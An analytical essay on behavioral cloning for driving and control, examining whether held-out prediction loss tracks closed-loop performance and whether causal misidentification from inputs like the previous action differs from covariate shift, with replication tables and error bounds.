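Held-out loss would still be of some use to engineers if reversals like these were rare. The best early evidence on how common they are comes from *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, varying the amount of data, network depth and loss function, among other choices. At several points in training, they measured each network's steering error on recordings and its success rate on 25 navigation trials.

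The correlation between squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39 across the better half of the networks in a town absent from the training data. The figure for all the networks may be higher, because dropping the worse half tends to weaken a correlation. It rose to 0.54 when the researchers measured the error on recordings in which they had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 when they also added images from two side-facing cameras. These recordings show the views a policy gets after a mistake, which the expert's normal driving doesn't produce.

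This remedy would only partly help with a brake light. If a side camera's image included the dashboard, the lamp would still correctly show the expert's last action. Disturbing the pedals would be more informative, because the lamp would then sometimes light up when the expert had no reason to brake.

Changing the error measure also helped. Absolute error had a correlation of 0.61 with success, and a measure that counted only the direction of steering (left, straight or right) had a correlation of 0.65. Counting the frames on which the steering error exceeded a set fraction of the expert's steering angle gave 0.64. Codevilla and colleagues tested this last measure as a way to choose between designs. In 12 comparisons, the network with the lowest score was the best driver 10 times. Choosing the network with the lowest squared error identified the best driver 6 times, and picking at random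 would have done so four or five times.

One of those comparisons shows how unstable the relation between error and driving can be. It tested four networks that differed only in regularization, meaning measures that discourage a network from memorizing its data. In the training town, the lower a network's squared error, the worse it drove. The network with the lowest error, 0.0007, finished 76% of its trials, and the one with the highest, 0.0014, finished 92%. In the new town, the ranking by error matched the ranking by driving exactly. Each network had 25 trials, so the difference between 76% and 92% is only four trials, and luck may explain some of this.

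Averaging can also hide large errors on a few frames. Codevilla and colleagues describe two networks with similar prediction error, one of which completed most of its trials while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. In the study's tests on real dashboard-camera video, the best network predicted the driver's action correctly 83.3% of the time overall, but only 50.7% of the time in turns.

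The 45 networks received the current image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", but not their own previous actions. Offline error can therefore be a poor guide to driving even when the inputs include no brake light, and a weak correlation between the two is not in itself evidence of causal misidentification. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, lists other reasons for the disagreement. For example, offline measures often penalize a policy for choosing a different but equally good maneuver, and they usually leave out how other drivers would respond to it.

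More recent driving systems often output a planned path instead of pedal and steering commands, and researchers score the path by its distance from the one the human drove. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared this distance with driving scores in simulation for seven published systems. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few systems, but the seven pairs of numbers printed in their paper give about −0.14.

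They also describe a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that resembles the brake-light story. A simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best systems on nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings. It could do so because speed and acceleration show what the driver is currently doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing for the next few seconds.

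NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, instead checks whether a planned path would hit anything or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. A policy that can't see its surroundings scores worse on these measures. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 65.6 for a network that receives only the car's own status, compared with 83.8 for an established camera-based system. On a harder version of the benchmark, in which other traffic can react, the scores are 12.7 and 23.1.

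NAVSIM scores also track simulated driving far better than distance from the human's path does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and simulated driving scores across eight systems. However, the system with the best safety scores ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in simulation, where it lost points for slow driving and timeouts. The systems also differed in their cameras, network designs and training data, and most of the driving scores probably came from single runs.

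Ordinary held-out recordings can provide some of the improvement. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues fed a policy's predicted commands into a mathematical model of a car and measured how far the resulting path strayed from the one the expert's commands produced. This error tracked success in simulation more closely than errors in the individual steering or acceleration commands did. The 2018 study had tried a cruder version, adding up speed-weighted steering errors over several frames, and found no benefit. Both methods start each prediction from a frame the expert produced, so a brake light would still be correct at the start of every test.

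The strongest evidence in favor of held-out loss comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study by the self-driving company Waymo. The researchers trained models of a single design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and tested them in 30-second driving simulations. As training compute increased, both prediction loss and the number of failed simulations fell. The researchers concluded that performance on recordings can be a good proxy for driving performance, and suggested that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared systems that differed in many ways at once.

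That is a reasonable explanation for part of the disagreement, but two features of the test made agreement more likely. A simulation counted as failed if the car collided or made much more or less progress than the human driver, so the driving measure rewarded imitation. The researchers also used separate simulated drives to adjust how assertive each policy was before comparing them.

Scores on recorded data can disagree with driving performance even when the model's design stays fixed. The paper on the driving system *iPad* (2025) compares 20 saved versions of one model from different points in its training. The versions that did better on collision measures in recorded traffic tended to drive worse in simulation, possibly because the recorded cars could not react to the policy.

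*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of four kinds of policy on a low-cost robot arm, supports a similar division outside driving. More demonstrations consistently improved each model's validation results. But the models' validation ranking was the reverse of their ranking on the real task, and copies of the same model trained from different random starting points performed differently on the arm despite nearly identical validation results.

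An engineer who adds data or computing power while keeping the inputs and design fixed therefore has some reason to trust a falling held-out loss. Waymo's comparison varied the scale of training and did not test a new input. In the Grand Theft Auto experiment, the new input was the only change, and the worse driver had the lower held-out loss in both orientations.

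## The 2019 experiments and attempts to repeat them

The Grand Theft Auto result doesn't show how the policy used its history. De Haan and colleagues reduced that ambiguity in their own experiments by choosing the extra input themselves. They added the previous action to the observation and compared the resulting policy with one that didn't receive it. Four other groups have since run similar tests, with results ranging from no visible harm to a loss of well over half the score.

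### Five tasks and a planted input

All five tasks were standard benchmarks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. The other three are Atari games: Pong and the driving games Enduro and UpNDown. The Atari policies saw two consecutive frames at a time, which gave them some information about movement.

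De Haan and colleagues used programs as the experts. They trained each one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score to maximize, and then recorded it performing the task. The training algorithms were DQN for MountainCar, TRPO for Hopper and PPO for the Atari games.

They then made two versions of each task. In the "confounded" version, the observation includes the previous action, as an extra, unlabeled number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small white digit on the screen in the Atari games. In the "original" version, the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper is random noise, and the Atari images are unaltered. They trained a policy on each version, using the same network architecture and the same demonstrations. When the confounded policy acts for itself, the added number or digit shows its own last action, just as the brake lamp did for network A.

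The noise gives the original policy as many inputs as the confounded policy. Without it, the confounded policy's worse performance could be due to merely having an extra input. The Atari games have no such control, since the digit appears in only one of the two versions. A randomly chosen digit would have shown whether clutter on the screen hurts performance by itself. The missing control matters little in Pong, because the real digit helped the policy predict the expert's actions, which a meaningless digit would not have done.

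### What the curves show

De Haan and colleagues plot reward against the number of training samples, showing the mean and standard deviation over five runs. With the original observations, reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the previous action added, the policy either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up. They report that this confounded policy did significantly worse on all five tasks.

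An appendix plots training and validation loss beside the reward. Both losses were often close to zero for both policies, so they were little help in predicting the difference in reward. In Pong, the confounded policy even had the lower validation loss.

Curves like these show which policy scores higher at a given amount of data, and whether the gap closes. They don't give exact rewards, and the paper has no table of rewards for this comparison, so nobody can check a re-run against exact figures. The curves also don't show what a policy was doing when it scored badly. A policy that kept repeating its last action and one that had simply learned the game less well would both produce a low curve.

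An error "close to zero" is also hard to interpret. Suppose the MountainCar expert takes 100 steps to leave the valley and reverses direction three times. A policy that always copies the last action agrees with the expert on about 97 of those steps, so its average error is about 3%. But when the policy controls the car, it pushes the same way forever and never leaves the valley, because the engine is too weak to climb the hill in one go.

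### A re-run with longer training

Spencer and colleagues ran behavioral cloning on a similar set of benchmarks in 2021 and found much less to worry about. They recorded 25 runs of a program expert on each task, trained for a long time, and tested policies with and without the previous action. A higher number is better in every row of their results:

| Task | Expert | Clone without previous action | Clone with previous action |
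|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |

The MountainCar score is minus the number of steps the car needs to get out. The clone scored about −105 when it saw the previous action and −108 when it didn't, so it evidently was not stuck repeating its last action. Both scores are well above the −137 that de Haan and colleagues reached in 2019 with their method for finding the causes. That suggests something besides the previous action lowered the 2019 scores, perhaps a weaker expert, less data or less training.

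The results for the walking robots are less reassuring. Adding the previous action lowered Ant's reward by 13% and Walker2d's by 17%. Walker2d's spread also more than doubled, as one would expect if the robot walked normally in most runs and fell over in a few. But if the spreads are standard deviations over seven random seeds, the number the paper gives for its main results, the drop is about 0.4 standard errors for Ant and 1.5 for Walker2d. These drops are not strong evidence of harm, but they don't rule it out.

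The HalfCheetah rewards illustrate how noisy the results are. The paper's main table lists a reward of 4605 for the clone without the previous action, while the appendix lists 4388 for the same kind of policy. That difference of 217 is over four times the difference in reward between the clones with and without the previous action.

Spencer and colleagues say they got reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments, including those from 2019, with "stronger optimization and different model classes". They take this as support for their claim that the earlier failures came from "model misspecification", meaning that the policies could not reproduce the expert's behavior exactly. However, they report a result with the previous action as an input for only one of the five 2019 tasks, MountainCar. They ran Hopper without the previous action, and the clone scored 3258 compared with the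 expert's 3554. They report no results for Atari games.

Several things differ between the two studies:

- **Experts.** Both used DQN for MountainCar. For the simulated robots, Spencer and colleagues used a different algorithm, called soft actor-critic, and different experts may repeat their actions to different degrees.
- **Data.** The 2019 study varied the number of demonstrations. The re-run reports one amount, 25 runs, which for MountainCar comes to roughly 2,500 steps.
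- **Networks and training.** The re-run used a layer of 64 units and 100,000 optimization steps for the simpler tasks. For the robots it used two layers of 512 units and 20 million steps.

The amount of data alone could explain why the results differ. Some confounded policies in the 2019 experiments caught up after enough demonstrations, and 25 runs may be enough for MountainCar.

Longer training could also matter, even when a policy's average error is already small. If training stops early, the network may not yet have learned to use the car's position and speed on the few steps where the expert reverses direction.

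Testing which explanation is right would require changing one thing at a time, for example by training on 5, 10 and 25 of the same runs, each for a short and a long period. The re-run shows that including the previous action does not always ruin a MountainCar policy, but it provides little evidence about Hopper or the Atari games.

### The 2022 replication

*Imitating, Fast and Slow*, by contrast, used very little data. It tested Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d with four expert runs each and kept only one step in twenty, leaving 200 observation-action pairs per task.

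The paper tested both the action nuisance and the state nuisance described earlier. For the action nuisance, random noise replaced the previous action at test time. For the state nuisance, the added number was, for instance, 1 in training whenever the robot moved faster than a set speed, and always 0 at test time.

Besides behavioral cloning, they tested generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. In GAIL, the policy practises in a simulator while a second network tries to distinguish its behavior from the expert's, and the policy earns reward for being hard to distinguish. The average rewards were:

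| Task | Expert | Method | No nuisance | Action nuisance | State nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3570 | Cloning | 127 ± 85 | 209 ± 121 | 203 ± 115 |
| Hopper | 3570 | GAIL | 3506 ± 337 | 579 ± 484 | 1733 ± 1402 |
| HalfCheetah | 9892 | Cloning | −359 ± 247 | −297 ± 308 | −409 ± 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 9892 | GAIL | 4059 ± 728 | 1367 ± 660 | 2492 ± 748 |
| Walker2d | 4585 | Cloning | 153 ± 162 | 160 ± 135 | 91 ± 175 |
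| Walker2d | 4585 | GAIL | 3847 ± 635 | 2052 ± 745 | 2628 ± 1237 |

The behavioral cloning results don't support the paper's conclusion that all the baselines fail because of the nuisance. The cloned Hopper policy earned less than 4% of the expert's reward without the nuisance, so its reward could hardly fall further, and its average was slightly higher with the nuisance. On Walker2d, Spencer and colleagues got 5349 from cloning, while this study got 153. Both used soft actor-critic experts, so differences in the amount of data and training probably explain most of the gap.

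GAIL lost 83% of its reward on Hopper, 66% on HalfCheetah and 47% on Walker2d with the action nuisance, and between 32% and 51% with the state nuisance. The paper's own method, which adds planning at test time, lost less.

But this test differs from the 2019 one, even though the paper presents the action nuisance as following it. In 2019, the slot still showed the previous action when the policy was in control, and the only change was that the action was now the policy's own. In 2022, when the policy was in control, the slot showed random values instead of an action.

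De Haan and colleagues also trained GAIL with and without the previous action, and its reward curves did not differ significantly. GAIL practises with its own last action in that slot, so it can learn that copying the slot goes badly, but it cannot learn what to do when the slot contains noise. The 2022 losses are therefore good evidence that imitation policies are fragile when a sensor's meaning changes, but weak evidence about the feedback in the dashboard example.

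### Repeats in Atari games

Two larger studies added the previous action to the observations in Atari games, and both included comparisons without it. One, by Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), is *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, which presents a method for reducing the problem. They note that the public code from 2019 covers only MountainCar, so they had to reimplement the earlier method for Atari. For demonstrations, they used 20 or 50 episodes per game, taken from the last ones that DQN agents played during training.

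Across 27 games, with eight training runs for each, the policy trained by ordinary behavioral cloning scored lower with the digit on the screen in 18 games, higher in eight and the same in one. If the digit made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, the average score fell modestly, from 82.0% to 73.2%.

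The effect is also inconsistent in the games most relevant for comparison with the 2019 experiments. The Pong score fell from 3.7 to 3.2, on a scale from −21 to 21, while the Enduro and UpNDown scores rose. One possible reason is that these policies saw only a single frame, which doesn't show which way anything is moving. The previous action gives a hint about that, so the digit may have both helped and harmed the policies.

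Park and colleagues confirmed one part of the 2019 result. In Pong with the digit present, they tracked validation accuracy and score during training and found that the two did not rise and fall together. The version of the policy with the best validation accuracy was not the one that played best.

The second study gives much stronger results. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. For each game and version, they trained eight models and tested each with 100 random seeds. The cloned policy scored lower in all 15 games when it was given the previous action, with a median drop of about 26%. Scores fell by 1% in Freeway, 58% in Qbert and 64% in DemonAttack.

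Fourteen of these games also appear in the 2021 study, where only nine of them had a lower score with the digit. The type of expert may explain the difference. A person tends to hold the joystick in one position for a while, whereas a DQN agent chooses a new action at every decision and may switch back and forth between two actions with almost equal estimated values. If so, the previous action predicts a person's next action better, and a policy cloned from a person is more likely to rely on it. Counting how often each expert repeated its previous action would be an easy way to check this.

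The test conditions may also have differed. Park and colleagues tested their policies with the digit still on the screen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the indicator as added to the training images. If it was missing during play, some of the drop would come from the changed screen, as in the 2022 study.

Here are the later results for the five tasks from 2019, all for behavioral cloning:

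| Task | Study | Without previous action | With previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Spencer and colleagues | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Hopper (noise in the slot at test time) | *Imitating, Fast and Slow* | 127 | 209 |
| Pong | Park and colleagues | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | Park and colleagues | 226.2 | 241.4 |
| Enduro | Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 318.7 | 291.0 |
| UpNDown | Park and colleagues | 3782 | 4221 |
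| UpNDown | Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 5662 | 4270 |

Only three of the seven comparisons agree with the 2019 finding that adding the previous action lowers reward, and only the UpNDown result with human players shows a large drop. The general effect has held up better than the individual results. Over many games, adding the previous action lowers reward more often than it raises it, but it won't necessarily do so in a particular game.

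### What a planted input can establish

Deliberately adding the input makes this a controlled experiment, because the demonstrations and the network stay the same and only the observation differs. Scores fell by more than half in Qbert and DemonAttack, and the change in observation is the obvious explanation. These experiments show that giving a cloned policy more information can make it worse.

The 2019 experiments can't show how often this happens when nobody has deliberately added a misleading input, because the researchers chose the input and made sure it was there. De Haan and colleagues say they did this to make evaluation easier. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues, including Jayaraman from the 2019 team, describe those tests as "simplified environments where a nuisance correlate is explicitly added".

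A planted digit is also unusually easy to use. It is always correct, always in the same place and never blurred. The earlier example of a camera and a light shows how much this can matter. There, the expert's action stays the same from one frame to the next 98% of the time, and the camera detects pedestrians correctly 95% of the time. Now suppose the policy reads the light correctly only a fraction $s$ of the time, with independent errors. The reading then matches the expert's current action with probability

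$$0.98\,s + 0.02\,(1-s).$$

The best predictor follows the light only if this is greater than 0.95, which requires $s$ to be above about 0.969. If the policy misreads the light in one frame out of 25, the best predictor follows the camera instead, and the car errs on 5% of frames rather than 50%. If the camera is right only 90% of the time, the light remains the better guide until the policy misreads it in about one frame out of 12. Whether a real dataset causes this failure therefore depends on how clearly it shows both the expert's last action and the reason for the next one. In a planted test, the researchers have already determined how clearly the data shows the last action.

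## The argument that this is ordinary covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues say an added input does harm because the policy mistakes an effect of the expert's action for a cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that cloning handles causes correctly whenever it has enough data and a flexible enough policy. They argue that the failure comes from a shortage of one or the other, and that feedback makes the failure worse.

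### The argument in steps

1. An observation $X$ and an action $A$ are confounded when $p(A \mid do(X))$ differs from $p(A \mid X)$.
2. In the 2019 tasks, the supposed confounder is the previous observation and action. The recordings contain both, so nothing is hidden and the two probabilities agree.
3. Cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$. With unlimited data, full coverage (every combination of inputs turns up in the recordings) and a realizable expert, the estimate converges on the expert's behavior.
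4. If a clone fails, then, it had too little data or its policy class was misspecified, meaning that no available policy matches the expert. The remaining errors fall in situations that feedback makes common.

The second step seems to contradict the example of the mechanic at the brake-light switch, where the two probabilities were far apart. But that comparison used the lamp alone, and a policy receives the whole observation. In de Haan and colleagues' diagram, the past $z$ affects the action only through the causes $x_C$, so

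$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_z p(z)\prod_i p(x_i \mid z)\; p(a \mid x_C)}{\sum_z p(z)\prod_i p(x_i \mid z)} = p(a \mid x_C),$$

which is also the value of $p(a \mid do(x))$. Once we know that a pedestrian is in the road, the driver brakes whether the pedal or the mechanic lit the lamp.

Spencer and colleagues are right about this step. A policy that fitted $p(A \mid X)$ perfectly for every observation would ignore the lamp, even without information about which inputs were causes. They also cite a 2020 proof by Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim that a learner can always imitate an expert who shares its policy space.

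The 2019 reward curves partly fit this explanation. Some policies caught up after more demonstrations, as expected if the problem was a lack of data. Others never caught up, and these may have been misspecified or may have needed still more data.

### Three regimes and their bounds

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes and bound the cost of cloning in each. The bounds use these symbols:

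- $T$ is the number of steps in a run.
- $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The expert is $\pi^*$ and the clone is $\hat\pi$.
- $\epsilon$ is the clone's error rate on the situations the expert met, which is what a held-out test estimates.
- $C$ is the largest density ratio. No situation is more than $C$ times as common in the clone's runs as in the expert's.
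- $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

With a finite $C$, cloning satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon).$$

The first term comes from averaging over the clone's situations instead of the expert's. The clone errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, so it errs at a rate of at most $C\epsilon$ in its own. Each error does at most $u$ damage, and there are $T$ steps. The second term does not involve a density ratio. Until its first mistake, the clone is on a route the expert might have taken, so the probability that it makes any mistake during the run is at most $T\epsilon$. That first mistake can spoil at most $T$ steps.

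The paper's first theorem, as printed, measures $\epsilon$ in the situations the clone encounters. That looks like a slip, because the $T^2\epsilon$ bound applies to errors in the situations the expert encounters.

| Regime | Can some available policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit every situation the clone reaches? | Extra cost of cloning | Extra cost with an interactive expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
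| Easy | Yes | Not required | None, once $\epsilon = 0$ | None |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with ratio at most $C$ | $\min(TCu\epsilon, T^2\epsilon)$ | $uT\epsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | $T^2\epsilon$ | $uT\epsilon$ |

In the last column, $\epsilon$ is the error rate on situations the learner itself produced, because DAgger trains on those. If cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u = 1$ and the extra cost is $T\epsilon$. But if a mistake cannot be undone, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and interactive training has the same $T^2\epsilon$ bound as cloning.

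Spencer and colleagues classify the standard benchmarks as belonging to the easy regime because plain behavioral cloning did well on them. They speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in real applications, but they measured no density ratios to support this.

### The bound in the pedestrian example

The earlier example of an imperfect camera and a light that shows the previous action belongs in the Goldilocks regime. No policy can match the expert using those inputs, but the expert's recordings contain every combination of pedestrian and light.

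For the policy that follows the light, "pedestrian present, light off" rises from 1% of recorded frames to 50% of a drive that starts with the light off, so $C = 50$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $u = 1$,

$$TCu\epsilon = T \times 50 \times 1 \times 0.02 = T.$$

The other term, $0.02\,T^2$, is larger than $T$ on any drive of more than 50 frames, so the bound guarantees nothing, since a policy can't make more than $T$ mistakes in $T$ frames. The true figure is $0.5\,T$. The bound is twice as high because half of the policy's errors in the recordings occur when a pedestrian has just left and the light is still on. The bound multiplies those errors by 50 too, although such frames never come up on a drive where the light stays off.

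The same calculation gives a much smaller density ratio for a policy that follows the camera. When that policy drives, the light shows its previous camera reading, and it is off in 6.8% of frames with a pedestrian. "Pedestrian present, light off" then makes up 3.4% of all frames, so $C = 3.4$.

| Policy | $\epsilon$ | $C$ | Bound on mistakes per frame | True mistakes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
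| Follows the camera | 5% | 3.4 | 17% | 5% |
| Follows the light | 2% | 50 | 100% | 50% |

The product $C\epsilon$ ranks the two policies correctly, unlike held-out error. This is good evidence for Spencer and colleagues' position, because the calculation uses no causal information. However, finding $C$ requires running the policy or simulating it.

We can also watch the errors build up. Suppose the policy that follows the light takes over from the expert at a random moment, with the light still showing the expert's last action. At step $t$, it is wrong with probability

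$$\frac{1 - 0.96^{\,t}}{2},$$

which is 2% on the first frame, 17% on the tenth and 44% on the fiftieth. The held-out error rate is accurate for the first frame only.

### When the recordings leave out a combination

Full coverage is hard to achieve. A competent driver never lets a pedestrian get within two metres of a moving car with the brakes off, so recordings of that driver can't show what to do there, however many are collected. A clone that doesn't start braking on time can reach that situation within seconds. The density ratio is then infinite, and only the $T^2\epsilon$ bound still applies.

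Missing combinations don't matter to a clone that makes no mistakes on the expert's route, because it never leaves that route. They do matter if the clone starts somewhere the recordings don't. Suppose engineers cut their recordings into clips and keep two kinds: clips with no pedestrian, and clips that begin when the car is already braking for one. The combination "pedestrian present, lamp dark" never appears. Two rules now fit every frame perfectly:

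- Brake when there is a pedestrian.
- Brake when there is a pedestrian and the lamp is lit.

On the road, a car following the second rule never starts to brake. Yet the learner's observations include everything the expert acts on, the expert's rule is among the candidates, and unlimited clips of the same kind would not help. Spencer and colleagues name full coverage as a condition, so the case doesn't refute their reasoning, but it does show that their diagnosis of "finite data regime and/or model misspecification" is incomplete. Causal knowledge helps here because someone who knows that drivers ignore the lamp can choose the first rule without new data.

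### When errors need not compound

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound made cloning look hopeless for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic when the expert is realizable. Let the total reward of a run lie between 0 and $R$, let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of candidate policies. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and training minimizes the logarithmic loss (cross-entropy, for a choice from a list), then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

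$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the run does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, 1,400 recorded runs are enough to keep the shortfall below about a tenth of $R$, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. A run is a failure if the clone and the expert would disagree at least once. Up to the first disagreement, they have been in the same situations, so the probability of failure is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the expert therefore give an estimate of this probability with no shift to correct for.

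This theorem allows the observation to include any input, even a misleading one such as a brake lamp or the previous action, provided that one of the candidate policies is the expert's. If the learner can see pedestrians perfectly, the lamp rule disagrees with the expert on two frames of every stop, so it fails on every drive that includes a stop. The pedestrian rule never fails, and the learner will find it given enough recorded drives. This is the same conclusion as the third step of Spencer and colleagues' argument, but the theorem also gives a figure for how much data is enough.

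Foster and colleagues also proved that, in this realizable setting, no interactive method can do better across all policy classes. DAgger's advantage must come from other conditions, such as a misspecified policy or special structure in the task.

Their experiments kept to the same setting, with each clone given the same network architecture as its expert, and varied the length of the run from 50 to 500 steps. The shortfall hardly changed with length in Walker2d and shrank slightly in the Atari game BeamRider. In Walker2d, validation loss predicted reward very well when they trained with the logarithmic loss. It predicted reward less well with squared error, where some policies with roughly the same validation loss earned different rewards. None of these tests added a misleading input. Foster and colleagues also write that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain instabilities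 like those reported in 2019.

### When they do

Without realizability, the length of the run matters again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and lists the 2019 and 2021 papers among the work suggesting that misspecification is why errors compound. It measures how far a policy is from the expert by the squared Hellinger distance between the probabilities they give to entire runs. If the best available policy is at a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$, cloning with the logarithmic loss can pick a policy at a squared distance of roughly $T\epsilon^2$, up to a ceiling, even with unlimited data.

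Every method that adds up a loss over single steps has this weakness in the worst case, including the interactive ones. Rohatgi and colleagues describe another estimator that avoids the weakness in principle but requires too much computation to use in practice.

Misspecification can arise when the expert sees more than the learner. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) proves that some policy limited to the learner's observations still performs nearly as well as the expert if the learner can usually infer what it doesn't see. The policy's shortfall is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the learner's best guess about the hidden state is wrong. But cloning won't necessarily pick that policy.

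These results formally cover a misleading input, but they do little to explain why such an input is worse than a poor camera. In the pedestrian example, the policy that follows the camera disagrees with the expert at least once in 99% of recorded 100-frame drives, compared with 87% for the policy that follows the light. Counting failed runs therefore favors the light, just as counting failed frames does. Counting failed runs does not distinguish a disagreement that would last one frame from one that would last the rest of the drive, and that difference makes the light dangerous.

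Errors can also compound without any misleading input. The results above apply best to tasks with a short list of actions. In driving, the clone's steering angle never matches the expert's exactly, so the clone deviates slightly at every step, and what matters is how fast those deviations grow. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by 1.1, a car that starts one millimetre off is almost 14 metres off after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that, for continuous control, no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out this exponential growth.

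### Three meanings of "distinct"

Whether causal misidentification is distinct from covariate shift depends on whether we are asking about its cause, its symptoms or its remedy.

Spencer and colleagues make the stronger argument about the cause. The lamp does no harm until the clone meets some situation more often than the expert did, and de Haan and colleagues agree that the failure requires a distributional shift. The lamp example helps explain where the errors occur. A policy that copies its last action errs exactly when the action should change, and each such error recreates the situation that produced it.

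The symptoms do differ. In the pedestrian example, adding the light cuts $\epsilon$ from 5% to 2% but raises $C$ from 3.4 to 50, so prediction improves while driving gets worse. Ordinary drift doesn't produce that reversal. In contrast, prediction and performance improved together in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). The study used 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations to compare policies that act on the current image with policies that act on an older one. An image from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action best, partly because people react with a delay. Policies using old images also completed at least as many tasks as the standard method of planning several actions at once, which itself beats acting on each new image. Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of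 the gain to errors compounding less.

An extra input also doesn't produce the reversal if it only makes learning harder, as the road map seems to have done in the Grand Theft Auto experiment.

An engineer can't work out which input to remove from the symptom or the density ratio alone. Suppose the engineer finds that "pedestrian present, light off" has become fifty times as common. Covering either the camera or the light would stop the policy from reacting to that combination. The causal diagram identifies the light as the input to remove, because the expert ignores it. Feedback also distinguishes the light from inputs such as the windshield wipers, which the policy's own driving doesn't shift. The policy's driving does affect the speedometer, but removing it isn't a solution because the expert needs it.

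The evidence on remedies is divided. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then used trial runs or expert queries to find the right subset. The trial runs took tens of episodes. DAgger, starting from the policy that saw its previous action, needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match an ordinary clone without that input. This difference makes sense because MountainCar with the previous action has three inputs, and so only eight subsets to search, while DAgger has to learn the right action in every new situation. But GAIL, which doesn't try to identify which inputs are causes, got a higher reward in Hopper than the search that used expert queries, though it needed about 1,500 practice runs.

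Spencer and colleagues propose a way to correct the shift. They use a simulator to estimate how much more often the clone meets each situation than the expert does, and weight the expert's frames accordingly. They could not test the idea on their benchmarks, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert.

In the pedestrian example, 340 of the 10,000 recorded frames have the light off and a pedestrian reported, and the expert brakes in 95 of them. With the weights, each of those 95 frames would count fifty times and each of the other 245 about once. Braking would then outweigh not braking by 4,750 to about 250, so the policy would learn to brake.

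Reweighting the frames works only if the weights depend on whether a pedestrian was really there. Weights computed only from the camera reading and the light would be the same for all 340 frames and leave the policy unchanged. The expert sees pedestrians that the camera misses, and Spencer and colleagues concede that this kind of hidden cause of the expert's actions can make a cloned policy fail even with unlimited data.

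## When the expert sees something the learner does not

A camera that misses some pedestrians is enough to create the kind of hidden cause that Spencer and colleagues concede is possible. A missed pedestrian affects both the dashboard light and the expert's next action, but the learner sees only what the camera records. The pedestrian is therefore a hidden confounder, unlike in the dashboard story, where the learner can see the pedestrian.

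### Finding the light off and switching it off

The earlier example had a camera that is right 95% of the time and an expert who does the same thing in consecutive frames 98% of the time. Consider the recorded frames in which the light is off and the camera reports a pedestrian. The expert is braking in 95 of every 340 of them, so

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{report},\ \text{light off}) = \frac{95}{340} \approx 0.28.$$

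Now suppose a mechanic switches the light off at random moments, whatever the expert has just done. An unlit light then carries no information about the street, and only the camera's report is left:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{report},\ do(\text{light off})) = 0.95.$$

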